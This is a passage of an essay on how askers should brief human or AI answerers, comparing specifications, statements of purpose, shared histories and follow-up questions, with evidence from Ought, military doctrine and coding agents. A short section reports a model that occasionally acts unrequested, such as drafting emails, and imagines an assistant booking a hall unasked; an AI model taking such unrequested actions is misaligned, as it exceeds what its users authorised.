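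Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave more weight to the differences between people and AI systems. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but if every answerer is a copy of one model, developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere, which makes a much better procedure practical. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. Shah had also predicted, before Ought tried dividing programming puzzles among people, that he would find it hard to explain a problem even to a copy of himself who did not know the answer.

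### Askers who think they have been clear

Hugh might hope to catch unclear questions by rereading them as if he were the copy. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, psychologists at the University of Chicago, tested a similar ability in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read out 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", while trying to convey a meaning that the experimenters had chosen, and a listener guessed the meaning. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, they still thought the listener had understood 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%.

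Speakers made more errors than the difference of 11 percentage points suggests, because they sometimes underestimated themselves too. Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* gives the rates as 46% for overestimates and 12% for underestimates. Both news reports say that 46% of apparent successes were really failures, but this does not fit the other figures. The numbers agree if speakers mistook 46% of their failures for successes and 12% of their successes for failures, since 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.72. In that case, they failed to notice nearly half of the misunderstandings, and these unnoticed failures made up about 18% of all the sentences.

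The speakers had to read the sentences as written, so they could rely only on tone of voice, whereas someone writing a brief can add words. Keysar and Henly suspected that people would do even worse with their own sentences, because nobody would have warned them about the ambiguity, but they did not test this in the experiment.

A study of hospital interns comes closer to real delegation, because interns handing over patients can choose what to say. According to the summary on the University of Chicago's *All research* page, for 60% of patients the incoming intern did not recognise what the departing intern considered the most important point, yet the interns thought the handovers were of high quality.

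Similarity between asker and answerer may make this worse. Carter, Epley and colleagues found in *Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers* that people overestimated how well they had conveyed an ambiguous phrase by more when the listener was a friend or spouse than when it was a stranger. They suggest that people watch for differences in point of view with a stranger but do so less with a friend. Nobody has tested this on copies, who would at least understand each other's habits of speech. But Hugh might well take even less care with a copy than with a friend, and forget that the copy has not read what he has just read.

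Keysar and Henly's second experiment suggests a partial remedy. They told 37 other people what the speakers had meant and played them the recordings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. An asker could therefore show each question to someone who knows its purpose but did not write it. This check would catch ambiguous wording better than omissions that neither person knew about.

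### Learning to write better briefs

Defenders of self-contained subquestions can accept all of this and reply that askers will improve with practice, as Anthropic's engineers did. ZenML reports that the engineers ran simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools, watching the agents work step by step until they could predict how an instruction would go wrong. They also automated some of this work. Willison highlights an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description to prevent the failures it had met. Later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, so one improvement helped every agent that came afterwards, as Shah's argument predicts. Those were models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. A tool description is much like a brief, because a reader who knows nothing else about the tool must be able to act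 on it.

These lessons were comparatively easy to learn because the failures were visible. A faulty tool returns an error, and duplicated searches appear in the logs. A true answer to the wrong question shows no sign of failure. The organiser's assistant replied promptly and correctly, so the organiser had no reason to write a different question next time. The answerer's confidence is little help either, since listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. Keysar and Henly concluded that speakers might get few reliable opportunities to learn how ambiguous they are.

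The final result can provide the missing feedback if somebody can judge it. Developers could train an orchestrator on thousands of research tasks with known answers and reward it for briefs that led to correct answers. But Ought wanted to divide up questions whose answers the supervisor could not judge, and the reward would be unreliable for those questions. Even when the result is plainly wrong, somebody has to work out which subquestion, out of perhaps thousands, caused the error. Wentworth regards this problem, known as credit assignment, as a major limit on organisations even when everyone in them shares a goal.

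Practice therefore helps most with distinctions that come up repeatedly. An orchestrator that had arranged many dinners and learned how they turned out would routinely specify the table layout, and would probably ask about crockery too. It would have less experience to draw on with an unfamiliar kind of problem. It could still follow Stuhlmüller's suggestion and ask another model which questions to put, but it would have to tell that model what the answers were for.

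## The view that stating the purpose works better than specifying the answer

Some people who write about delegation think the asker should explain what the answer is for and let the answerer work out what would be useful. For example, someone organising a dinner may not know which details of a hall matter, but they can say that they are planning a dinner.

### Mission command

Armies have delegated in this way since the nineteenth century. In what the US Army calls mission command, a commander gives subordinates a task and the reason for it, and they decide how to carry it out. The practice began in Prussia, where reformers concluded after Napoleon's victory at Jena that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan could be relied on with certainty beyond the first encounter with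 the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave the tactical details to their subordinates.

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes how commanders should pass on the reason for an operation. They personally prepare a statement called the commander's intent, which may have three parts. The purpose explains how the operation serves the plans of the commander above. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as control a piece of ground, whichever unit does it. The end state is the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over, so it amounts to a list of success criteria. The Army thinks a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

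One of the Army's examples is a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted all parts of the Union army to work together towards a common centre. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's war resources. Grant added that he was not giving Sherman a plan of campaign. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. An officer who knew only that he had to attack Johnston would have had less reason to think about Banks.

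Mission command still specifies a good deal. Besides the intent, an order tells each unit who is to do what, when, where and why, and, where necessary, how to coordinate with other units. The US Army advises commanders to emphasise the results in these orders and leave out the method. A commander who follows this advice therefore states the purpose and the success criteria together. The same advice would remove the instructions about which sources to try first from the four-part brief for the hall, but it would keep the request for a seated figure. Military practice therefore supports leaving out the method more than it supports leaving out the criteria.

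### Two levels of purpose

The Army also has a rule that soldiers two levels below a commander should easily remember and clearly understand that commander's intent. For example, a company commander, whose company belongs to a battalion within a brigade, should know what both the battalion commander and the brigade commander are trying to achieve. Each commander's intent must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. In principle, the aims at the top then shape every order below, even though the soldiers at the bottom never read them.

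In a question tree, the same rule would tell an answerer what the asker will do with the answer and what the asker's own asker wants. Suppose that a charity's trustees have told the organiser to arrange the dinner to raise money. The organiser could write to the assistant:

"The trustees are holding a dinner for 200 donors on 6 March to pay for a minibus. I have to choose the venue by Friday. Everyone must be able to sit and eat in one room. Find out whether this hall would do."

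This takes 43 words, just over half as many as the four-part brief. Knowing about the dinner and the date would let the assistant notice problems such as too little crockery or a closure for repairs. Knowing about the fundraising, which comes from one level further up, would prompt them to mention any charity discount the owner offers. They probably don't have to know why the charity needs a minibus.

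Two levels would also have helped in William Saunders's example, where someone has to find the best action according to a description of the user's values. An answerer who knew the asker was trying to work out what the user wanted would have a reason to reject an action the user would obviously hate.

Under this rule, an answerer at the bottom of a deep tree has no more to read than one near the top. Ought's thought experiment has two layers of assistants, so the original purpose would reach all 10,100 of them, though writing each statement would take work. In a deeper tree, people three levels down would have to rely on the askers above them to preserve what mattered about the root question. The US Army argues that knowing the intent two levels up helps subordinates make decisions that serve a common aim. That is a good reason to send more than one level of purpose, but it does not show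 that two is the best number.

### Why a specification runs out

The Army argues for mission command on the grounds that no plan can account for every possibility. The enemy may do something unexpected, a road may become impassable, or a unit may use up its supplies too fast. When instructions stop making sense, subordinates who know only the instructions have nothing to guide them, while those who also know the purpose can look for another way to achieve it.

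Economists and legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would specify what the person doing the work receives for every action in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

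Most of the reasons given for such gaps apply to a subquestion too. People drafting a contract may not think of every circumstance that matters, just as the organiser does not think of table layouts. They may think of a circumstance but decide it isn't worth the effort of writing down, as an organiser might with parking or heating. They may be unable to describe what they want without ambiguity. Or they may expect to learn more later and plan to renegotiate, which is similar to letting an answerer ask questions.

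Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. In an example they borrow, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody then puts a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on moving boxes, the robot will knock the vase over. A person with an equally narrow contract would walk around the vase, because people read unwritten terms into their agreements and know that courts, employers and neighbours would hold them responsible for the damage.

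This example complicates the case for stating the purpose, because the person relies on shared norms to spare the vase and does not need to know what the boxes are for. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also imagine that the boxes contain equipment urgently needed for trauma patients, and that nobody cares about broken vases. The right action is then to knock the vase over if going around it would take too long. A carrier who did not know about the patients would follow the ordinary norm and deliver the equipment late. An answerer can infer from norms what people usually want, so the asker most needs to explain the purpose when it makes a case unusual.

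A more drastic remedy from economics is to "sell the firm" to the person doing the work. If that person's unspecified decisions affect the joint profit more than anyone else's, it can be best for them to own the business and keep what it earns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving a robot the true human utility function. They ask whether a system that tags photographs for a social network should also be rewarded according to the network's advertising revenue and publicity. Selling the firm changes what the worker wants as well as what they know, whereas a sentence about a charity dinner changes only what the assistant knows. That is enough if the assistant already wants to help.

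Their survey also describes a risk of relying on precise criteria. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can work better for this reason. Similarly, an assistant judged on producing one number within 15 minutes has little reason to read the rest of the hire page. But the economic result concerns rewards, so it applies less clearly to an instruction that carries no reward or penalty.

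### Giving a model the reason for an instruction

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining the purpose of instructions to its Claude models for much the same reason. Anthropic considers it more effective to tell Claude that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce ellipses than to tell it only never to use them. It expects Claude to generalise from the explanation. Claude might also avoid tables and emoji, for instance, which the developer has not mentioned.

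Anthropic's improved instruction adds the purpose but keeps the ban on ellipses, so the example is a better argument for sending both than for replacing the specification with the purpose. The ban covers ellipses, and the explanation helps with cases the developer didn't foresee.

Anthropic provides a template for stating the purpose of a request to Claude Fable 5, which it released in 2026. The user fills in the larger task, the people it is for and what the result will allow them to do, and then makes the request. Like the Army's rule, the template includes the needs of someone other than the asker. Anthropic says the model can then connect the task to relevant information instead of inferring the intent. It also warns that instructions developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this one and can make its work worse.

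Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) compares the prompt to a map that leaves out parts of the work. When the model comes across something the prompt doesn't cover, it has to act on its best guess of what the user wants, and this happens more often in longer jobs. A stated purpose should improve those guesses, but Anthropic gives no measurements of how much.

### Whether officers did what their commander intended

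Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, tested how well officers act on a stated purpose after a plan has broken down. In a study he described in 2000, he gave four battalion commanders a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. Each commander and their staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

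Shattuck then gave each company commander two reports on the battle. In one, the company could no longer carry out its mission but could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck thought the battalion commanders' statements contained enough information to guide a decision in both situations. He asked the battalion commanders what they would expect each company to do, and later showed them what the company commanders had decided.

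The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck thought this was too generous. Three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misinterpreted the information. The battalion commanders accepted another three that differed substantially from what they had described, because the company commanders were thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matching decisions (34%).

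The lower figure is the better measure of whether the officers had understood the intent. The higher one is closer to what an asker cares about, because a decision can serve the purpose even if the officer reached it by luck. Neither figure measures how many decisions were good, since a company commander could have found a different solution that was just as effective. Shattuck also deliberately tested only situations that the orders had not covered, so the officers' decisions might have matched much more often in an operation that went mostly to plan.

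Shattuck had no comparison group whose orders left out the statement of intent, so his results can't show how much the statement helped. The company commanders who matched their superior's intent referred to the statement, while those who failed generally did not. This suggests that the statement helped the officers who consulted it, though they may just have been more careful. Some of the others kept to their assigned mission even when events nearby threatened the battalion's larger aims, which a statement of intent should prevent. They had the purpose in writing and had spent a week planning around it, but did not use it when they needed it.

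Shattuck also found no sign that company commanders who had worked longer for their battalion commanders did better, though their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. Sometimes the two officers disagreed about the meaning of a standard military term such as "delay". A short statement of purpose depends on the reader understanding its words as the writer did, and even officers trained in the same doctrine did not always manage that.

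Commanders also find it hard to write statements of intent. The 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected ranged from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck quotes one by a brigade commander who was proud of how clearly he wrote them. Most of it, however, assigned a method to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked what his own unit should do, the brigade commander pointed to one job and told him that if he got it wrong, another unit could not get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one.

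### Whether a purpose makes people work better

Stating a purpose might also help by making people try harder. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) studied this on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark objects in medical images, without telling them it was an experiment. One group learned that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who thanked them. A second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group also received no reason and learned that their work would be discarded.

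Telling people the purpose led them to do more work. Of those told about the tumour cells, 80.6% labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those given no reason. Although the pay fell with each image, from 10 cents to a minimum of 2, 45.6% of the first group labelled five or more, compared with 37.1% of the second.

Telling workers the purpose of the task had little effect on the quality of their work. Chandler and Kapelner measured quality by the share of cells that a worker marked within two pixels of the centre. Knowing the purpose raised this share by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points among American workers, a borderline statistically significant result, but did not improve among Indian workers. Telling workers that their work would be thrown away had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points.

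These quality comparisons include only people who labelled at least one image. Since more people took part when told the purpose, stating it may have brought in some less careful workers, whose results would have hidden a small improvement among the rest. The experiment also can't separate the effect of knowing the purpose from that of being thanked.

More importantly, Chandler and Kapelner's experiment does not settle whether stating a purpose leads to more useful answers, because the purpose gave people no information they needed. Every group watched the same instructions on how to mark the objects and was told to click as close to the centre as possible. Knowing about the tumour research could affect people's effort, but it did not change where they should click. A fairer test would leave something open, such as whether to mark a cell that the edge of the image cuts in half. Researchers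 might want that cell marked if they were counting cells, but not if they were measuring them.

The scenes in which someone asks for a blanket are better evidence on this point, because participants suggested different substitutes when the blanket was for a sleepover than when it was for packing a mirror. The increase in quantity on Mechanical Turk came from people who could stop working whenever they liked. A subagent does not usually have to be persuaded to keep working, so the informational benefit of a purpose is likely to matter more when delegating to one.

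### When the answerer does too much

A purpose can also encourage an answerer to do more than answer the question. An assistant who knows the organiser needs a venue by Friday might find that the hall is suitable and put down a deposit. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or backing up code.

The usual reply is that the asker can state boundaries along with the purpose. Anthropic suggests telling the model to report its findings and stop when a user is only describing a problem or asking a question. The organiser could add "Don't book anything" to the message about the dinner. But a list of forbidden actions is also a specification, and it will be incomplete for the same reasons as the others. The organiser might forbid a booking but forget to rule out a phone call to the caterer.

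A general boundary can cover more of these cases. Anthropic recommends that the model pause before anything destructive or irreversible, when the scope of the work really changes, or when it needs something only the user can provide. It has found that listing every situation is unnecessary. The US Army likewise expects subordinates to follow orders until those orders no longer suit the situation. They should then consider whether a different action would serve the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits would outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation.

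Judging that risk is difficult for someone who can't see what the others are doing. During Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target and a route, then exercised very little control over how they fought. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of strong control. The US Army therefore recommends tighter control for operations in which several units must coordinate closely, such as a helicopter assault, and more freedom for a pursuit.

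Delegated questions differ in the same way. Three assistants each looking into a different hall can safely use their own judgement. But if one is arranging the tables, another the food and a third the staff for the same evening, none of them should decide alone that a standing buffet would serve the purpose just as well.

An answerer may also stay within the boundaries and still guess wrongly about what would satisfy the asker. At Callington, the assistant might reply that the hall won't do because it seats only 120 at round tables. If they left out the number, the organiser couldn't consider moving some guests to a marquee. One more sentence of specification, asking for the figures behind the conclusion, would prevent this, but the assistant would still be guessing whether a marquee was acceptable. The Army wants subordinates to consult their commander before departing from orders, if there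 is time, but a subagent that can only return a final answer can't do this.

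## The view that the answerer needs the full history or the chance to ask

Askers who specify the answer or state the purpose must decide what to tell the answerer before the work starts. According to a third view, nobody can do this reliably. An organiser who doesn't know that table layouts matter won't mention them, and can't tell which of the trustees' remarks will matter either. The asker should therefore hand over the whole history of the task, or let the answerer ask for information as they work.

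### Passing on everything

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for handing over the history in a June 2025 post, "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* retells Yan's main example. An orchestrator has to produce a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a small bird between green pipes. It tells one subagent to "build the moving background with green pipes and hit boxes" (invisible outlines used to detect collisions). The subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., an older game that also has green pipes. A second subagent, told to build a bird that the player can move up and down, makes one that moves nothing like the bird in Flappy Bird.

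The Mario background could meet every condition in the instruction, just as "yes" was a correct answer about the hall. Adding "for a Flappy Bird clone" to the instruction would probably have prevented the mistake. In a second version of the example, each subagent also receives the original task, and both parts are recognisably Flappy Bird. The example therefore supports stating the purpose at least as well as it supports passing on the history.

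Yan bases his case for sharing the full history on longer jobs. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with him, he describes users who go back and forth with an agent many times while the subagents' tasks become more nuanced, until the orchestrator fails to pass on some detail. By then the context includes the files the agent has examined, the questions it has asked and the answers it has received. *Cognition / Devin* summarises Yan's rule as sharing full agent traces, which are complete records of what an agent has read and done, and not just individual messages.

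In the hall example, the organiser would forward all the correspondence about the dinner. It might include an email in which the cheapest caterer says they don't supply plates. Nobody writing a brief about seating would think to include that email, but an assistant who had read it would see why it matters that Callington has crockery for only 120. The correspondence might also show that the trustees had already rejected a marquee, so the assistant would not have to guess whether one was acceptable.

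Yan thought agents were worse than human engineers at this. When he works with a colleague, he keeps track of what they know, what they don't understand and what he has to tell them. He thought this took considerable intelligence and that the models of 2025 had not mastered it. He concluded that systems of collaborating agents were fragile, partly because the agents could not share context thoroughly enough, and he recommended a single agent for most work.

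### What Cognition changed in 2026

Yan revised this advice on 22 April 2026 in a follow-up, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition reports in its summary of the post that a narrower class of systems now works, in which several agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means that only one agent makes changes, while the others can investigate, advise or review.

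Yan kept the principle of sharing context. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the follow-up, describes how Cognition applied it to a "smart friend" setup, in which a small, fast model does the work and can consult a larger, more expensive one when it has difficulty. If the small model sent only part of its context, it might leave out something the larger one needed. Cognition therefore has it send a full copy of its context, called a fork, and encourages it to ask a broad question such as "what should I do?"

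A broad question matters as well as the full history. If the organiser forwards all the correspondence but asks "Does the hall hold 200 people?", "yes" is still literally correct. If the organiser sends the same emails and asks "What should I do about the venue?", the assistant has to think about tables.

Cognition also found it useful for the larger model to offer guidance that the small model had not requested. Sometimes the small model's question depended on a file it had never opened. By default, the larger model would speculate about the file's contents, but Cognition wanted it to tell the small model to read the file and ask again.

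The arrangement worked poorly when SWE-1.5, a fast model made by Cognition, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help, because SWE-1.5 was too weak at deciding when to ask and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better, though not as well as Cognition wanted. Pairing Claude and GPT models, both among the strongest available, produced real gains on difficult problems, but ZenML gives no figures.

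Cognition made one deliberate exception to sharing context, for an agent that reviews code without having seen how Devin wrote it.

Devin can now also manage other copies of itself on jobs that take a week. In a 2026 interview for Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan said that Cognition had tried letting the copies message each other freely, but the result was chaotic. Having one Devin divide the work into relatively isolated parts was more practical. He was still optimistic about closer collaboration because Devin now sometimes told him he was wrong. Two agents that have seen different information might then work out which of them is right. According to ZenML, making the managed system coherent took more work on context than Cognition had expected. Open problems include how to transfer context between agents "without drowning the receiver".

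### The cost of a long history

Dividing a task is supposed to spare each worker from reading everything, but if an orchestrator gives its whole trace to five subagents, each of them has to process all of it. Yan acknowledged in 2025 that an agent that collects everything will eventually have more context than the model can handle, especially near the end of a long task. The problem is growing as tasks get longer. Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that Cognition released agents in November 2026 that can oversee software projects for days or weeks.

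A long context can also make a model's decisions worse, an effect known as context rot. A subagent might therefore fail to act on the purpose even when it is in its context. Some of the company commanders in Shattuck's study likewise ignored their superior's intent although they had it in writing.

Cognition responded in 2025 by training a specialised model to compress the history to its important parts. The next agent then has less to read, but the compressor has to predict what that agent will need, which is the problem that passing on everything was meant to avoid. A summary of the organiser's correspondence would probably keep the date and the number of guests but could easily leave out the caterer's remark about plates.

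Developers can also use caching, which reuses the computation for text that a model has already processed. Yan considers it important for systems with subagents. Caching reduces the computation needed to process a copied history but does not shorten the history.

People have trouble with inherited histories too. Ought (2018) ran an experiment called Relay, in which people took turns working on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes each. Every participant could see the original problem and the notes that earlier participants had left. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles but solved only four. The low success rate is not good evidence against shared histories, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone. Participants also found it hard to trust notes from strangers, who did sometimes introduce bugs. It seemed to help when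 participants spent part of a turn making the history into a brief for the next person, by organising and simplifying the information and restating the problem in simpler terms.

In *Agentics*, a software developer who writes as theahura (2026) says they had expected transcripts of past sessions to explain why code existed and what users had wanted. Their company built a product on that idea, but they found that giving agents the ability to search old transcripts did not improve performance on software tasks at all, provided the agents had other forms of context. This is one company's experience, and it concerns past sessions, whereas Yan wants subagents to have the trace of the current job. Still, it suggests that a raw transcript may add little once an agent has the code and good documents.

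If a subagent needs most of the history, it may be simpler not to use one. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to consider merging some subagents back into the main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, a single agent with "skills", sets of specialised instructions loaded when needed, frequently produced better work than a design with subagents, and was often cheaper and faster. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms the main agent's performance, when tasks can run in parallel in contexts that are later discarded, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

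### Material the answerer can open

An agent that loads instructions when it needs them doesn't have to read everything in advance. Ought had built the same idea into its question-answering systems, where an answerer can open a pointer to read the text behind it. Ought describes Mosaic, the web app it built for experiments, as a tool for repeatedly dividing questions with pointers. Participants could put a passage in square brackets to mark it for use elsewhere.

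Pointers matter most when the answerer is allowed to read only a little. In its early Mosaic experiments, Ought generally gave people 90 seconds in each workspace, but this made them frantic. It came to prefer a limit on text, for example 400 characters of input and 400 of output. The 43-word message about the donors' dinner would take up about half the input limit. The organiser's correspondence would not fit, but a pointer to it would, and the assistant could open just the part that seemed relevant.

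A pointer can lead to the purpose as well as to facts such as the hall's floor plan. If the organiser attaches a document called "Plan for the donors' dinner, 6 March", the assistant will learn from the title alone that the guests will be eating. In a deep tree, an answerer could open the asker's workspace, follow a pointer to the workspace above it, and continue until the subquestion made sense. Only puzzled answerers would need to do the extra reading.

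This gives the answerer less to read than sending everyone the full history, but the answerer has to decide what to open. An assistant who thinks "Does the hall hold 200 people?" is clear has no reason to look at the plan, and a vaguer title, such as "Notes", would not prompt them to. The asker also has to have written down the relevant information. If the trustees rejected the marquee over the telephone and nobody recorded it, the answerer won't find that decision in any document.

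### Asking the asker

A follow-up question can get information that only the asker knows. Suppose the assistant opens Callington's hire page and finds separate capacities for standing, theatre rows and two kinds of table. They ask, "Standing, in rows, or seated for a meal?" The organiser replies, "Seated for a meal, at round tables." The assistant can now report that the hall seats 120.

The exchange takes 15 words, compared with 43 for the message about the purpose and 78 for the four-part brief. It succeeds even though neither person knew enough at the start to write a good question. The organiser knew about the meal but not that the layout affected capacity, while the assistant learned about the layouts from the hire page but didn't know about the meal.

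This partly answers Wentworth's contract example, because a lawyer can ask about facts that the business owner would not think to mention. But lawyers already question their clients, and Wentworth was still pessimistic. In the hall example, one distinction with a few possible values is missing, while a contract may have hundreds, some of which may become apparent only after the lawyer and the owner have settled others.

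The assistant could also have avoided the exchange by sending all four figures. This is better when the alternatives are easy to find and the asker can easily choose between them, but a question is more useful when each alternative would take an afternoon to investigate.

The payoffs in the earlier example can show when a question is worth the interruption. The organiser gained 5 from the right figure and lost 5 from misreading the wrong one, a difference of 10. If the assistant is 90% sure which figure the organiser wants, guessing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the assistant should ask if the organiser would lose less than 1 by replying. If the assistant is 99% sure, the threshold falls to 0.1. But this calculation uses the assistant's own estimate of their chance of being right, and the assistant in the original example had no doubts.

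The asker must also be available to reply. A subagent that can return only a final answer could use that answer to ask its question, and the orchestrator could delegate the task again with more detail. Cognition's smart friend does something similar when it tells the small model to read a file and come back. But if the second attempt starts in a fresh context, the new subagent may have to repeat the reading that led to the question.

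### How librarians find the need behind a question

Librarians have long used follow-up questions for this purpose, in what they call the reference interview. The best-known account is *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) by Robert Taylor, an information scientist, who drew on interviews with librarians and information specialists. He distinguished four stages between a reader's need for information and the question the librarian hears. The hall question could have developed in the same way.

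| Stage | Taylor's description | The organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A need the person may not be able to express | A vague worry about the venue |
| Conscious need | An ill-defined description in the person's own mind | "Will this place be all right for the dinner?" |
| Formalised need | A clear statement of what the person wants to know | "Can all 200 donors sit and eat in the hall?" |
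| Compromised need | The question as put to the library | "Does the hall hold 200 people?" |

Taylor called the last stage "compromised" because people adapt their questions to what they think the library can provide. A reader who assumes the catalogue lists only broad subjects may ask for books about one of those. The organiser may likewise have asked what the hall "holds" because they expected venues to publish a single capacity.

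A skilled librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the formalised need, and sometimes to the conscious one, before deciding how to search. Taylor identified five kinds of information that librarians look for when they talk with a reader: the subject, the reader's objective and motivation, the reader's personal background, how the question relates to the way the library organises its material, and what kind of answer the reader would accept. The objective and motivation are the purpose, and the kind of answer the reader would accept is close to the success criteria.

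Taylor noticed that people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. This supports asking about the purpose first. For example, an organiser who has never hired a hall might not know which layout they need, but could easily say what the event is.

The librarian has an advantage over most answerers in a question tree, because the reader at the desk knows what prompted the question. An asker three levels down may know only the subquestion they were given. They could explain how an answer would help them with it, but someone further up would have to explain why that subquestion was asked. A follow-up question might then have to be passed up several levels and the reply passed back down.

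### Restating the task

Armies check understanding with a method that does not rely on the answerer to think of a question. In the US Army, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order. They tell the commander how they understand the commander's intent, their own tasks, and how their mission relates to those of other units. Later, after they have had time to plan, they give a back-brief explaining how they intend to accomplish the mission.

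An assistant who did the same might write, "I'll look up the standing capacity and say yes if it's 200 or more." The organiser would see the mistake immediately, although the assistant had not suspected one. The restatement has to go beyond the asker's own words to be useful, because "I'll check whether the hall holds 200 people" would have reassured the organiser without exposing the problem.

Some coding agents work in a similar way. According to *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Devin begins a task by reading the code and writing a plan, which the user can inspect. Devin also reports how confident it is in the plan, so that the user knows how closely to supervise. The plan is more useful than the confidence report for catching a misread purpose, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may still be very confident.

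In Shattuck's study, the company commanders had all briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders, but in situations the orders did not cover, only about half of their decisions matched their superiors' intent. A commander can learn from a back-brief that a subordinate has misread the plan, but learns less about what the subordinate will do when the plan no longer applies.

### Whether AI agents ask

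Follow-up questions help only if the answerer asks them, and language models often did not in experiments published in 2025. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard rewrote the descriptions of programming problems to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. Models wrote code without asking for clarification in more than 60% of their responses.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents vague versions of real software issues, along with a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions. The agents tended not to ask unless their instructions encouraged it, and had trouble telling vague descriptions from complete ones. When they did ask, they performed up to 74% better than when they worked from the vague description alone.

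An agent also has to ask the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked one necessary piece of information and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school-level mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models could struggle to find the right question even when they could solve the complete problem.

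These failure rates come from models that are well out of date. Agents do ask questions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks, the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. That doesn't show whether it asked whenever it should have. Asking is likely to remain useful after these failure rates no longer apply, because even a very capable model cannot work out a fact that only the asker knows.

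All three experiments also made asking easier than it often is in a question tree. The researchers had created a specific gap in each task, and the model could get the missing information just by asking. An organiser who hasn't thought about the tables could only reply "I don't know" if the assistant asked whether they should be round or oblong. The question would still be useful, because the organiser would learn that there was a decision to make.

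### Answerers who do not know that anything is missing

The most serious difficulty for this view is that someone who sees nothing wrong with a subquestion will not ask about it. Suppose a hall's website gives only one figure, "Capacity: 200". The question seems simple and the answer seems complete, so the assistant replies "yes". They could have the whole correspondence and the organiser's telephone number and still use neither. Yan raised a version of this problem in 2025, when he listed knowing when to involve a human among the skills agents lacked.

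Sending the full history partly avoids the problem, because the assistant might come across the dinner without looking for it. With pointers and follow-up questions, the assistant reads less but loses that chance. An asker who wants to limit the reading could send one sentence about the purpose with the subquestion and provide the rest as pointers. The assistant would then know about the dinner from the start and could ask whether 200 was a standing or seated figure.

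Another remedy is to make some questions compulsory. Cognition faced the same difficulty with its smart friend, since a weak model may not recognise when a task is too hard for it. According to ZenML, possible solutions include having the weak model consult the stronger one at least once on every task, to check for overlooked difficulties, and telling it always to do so for certain kinds of problem, such as conflicting edits to the same code. Cognition considers this fundamentally a matter of training, and plans to train future models for this kind of exchange. An assistant who deals with venues could follow a rule of always asking what the event is before reporting a capacity. The rule's author would have to know that capacities are often ambiguous, but would need to learn this only once.

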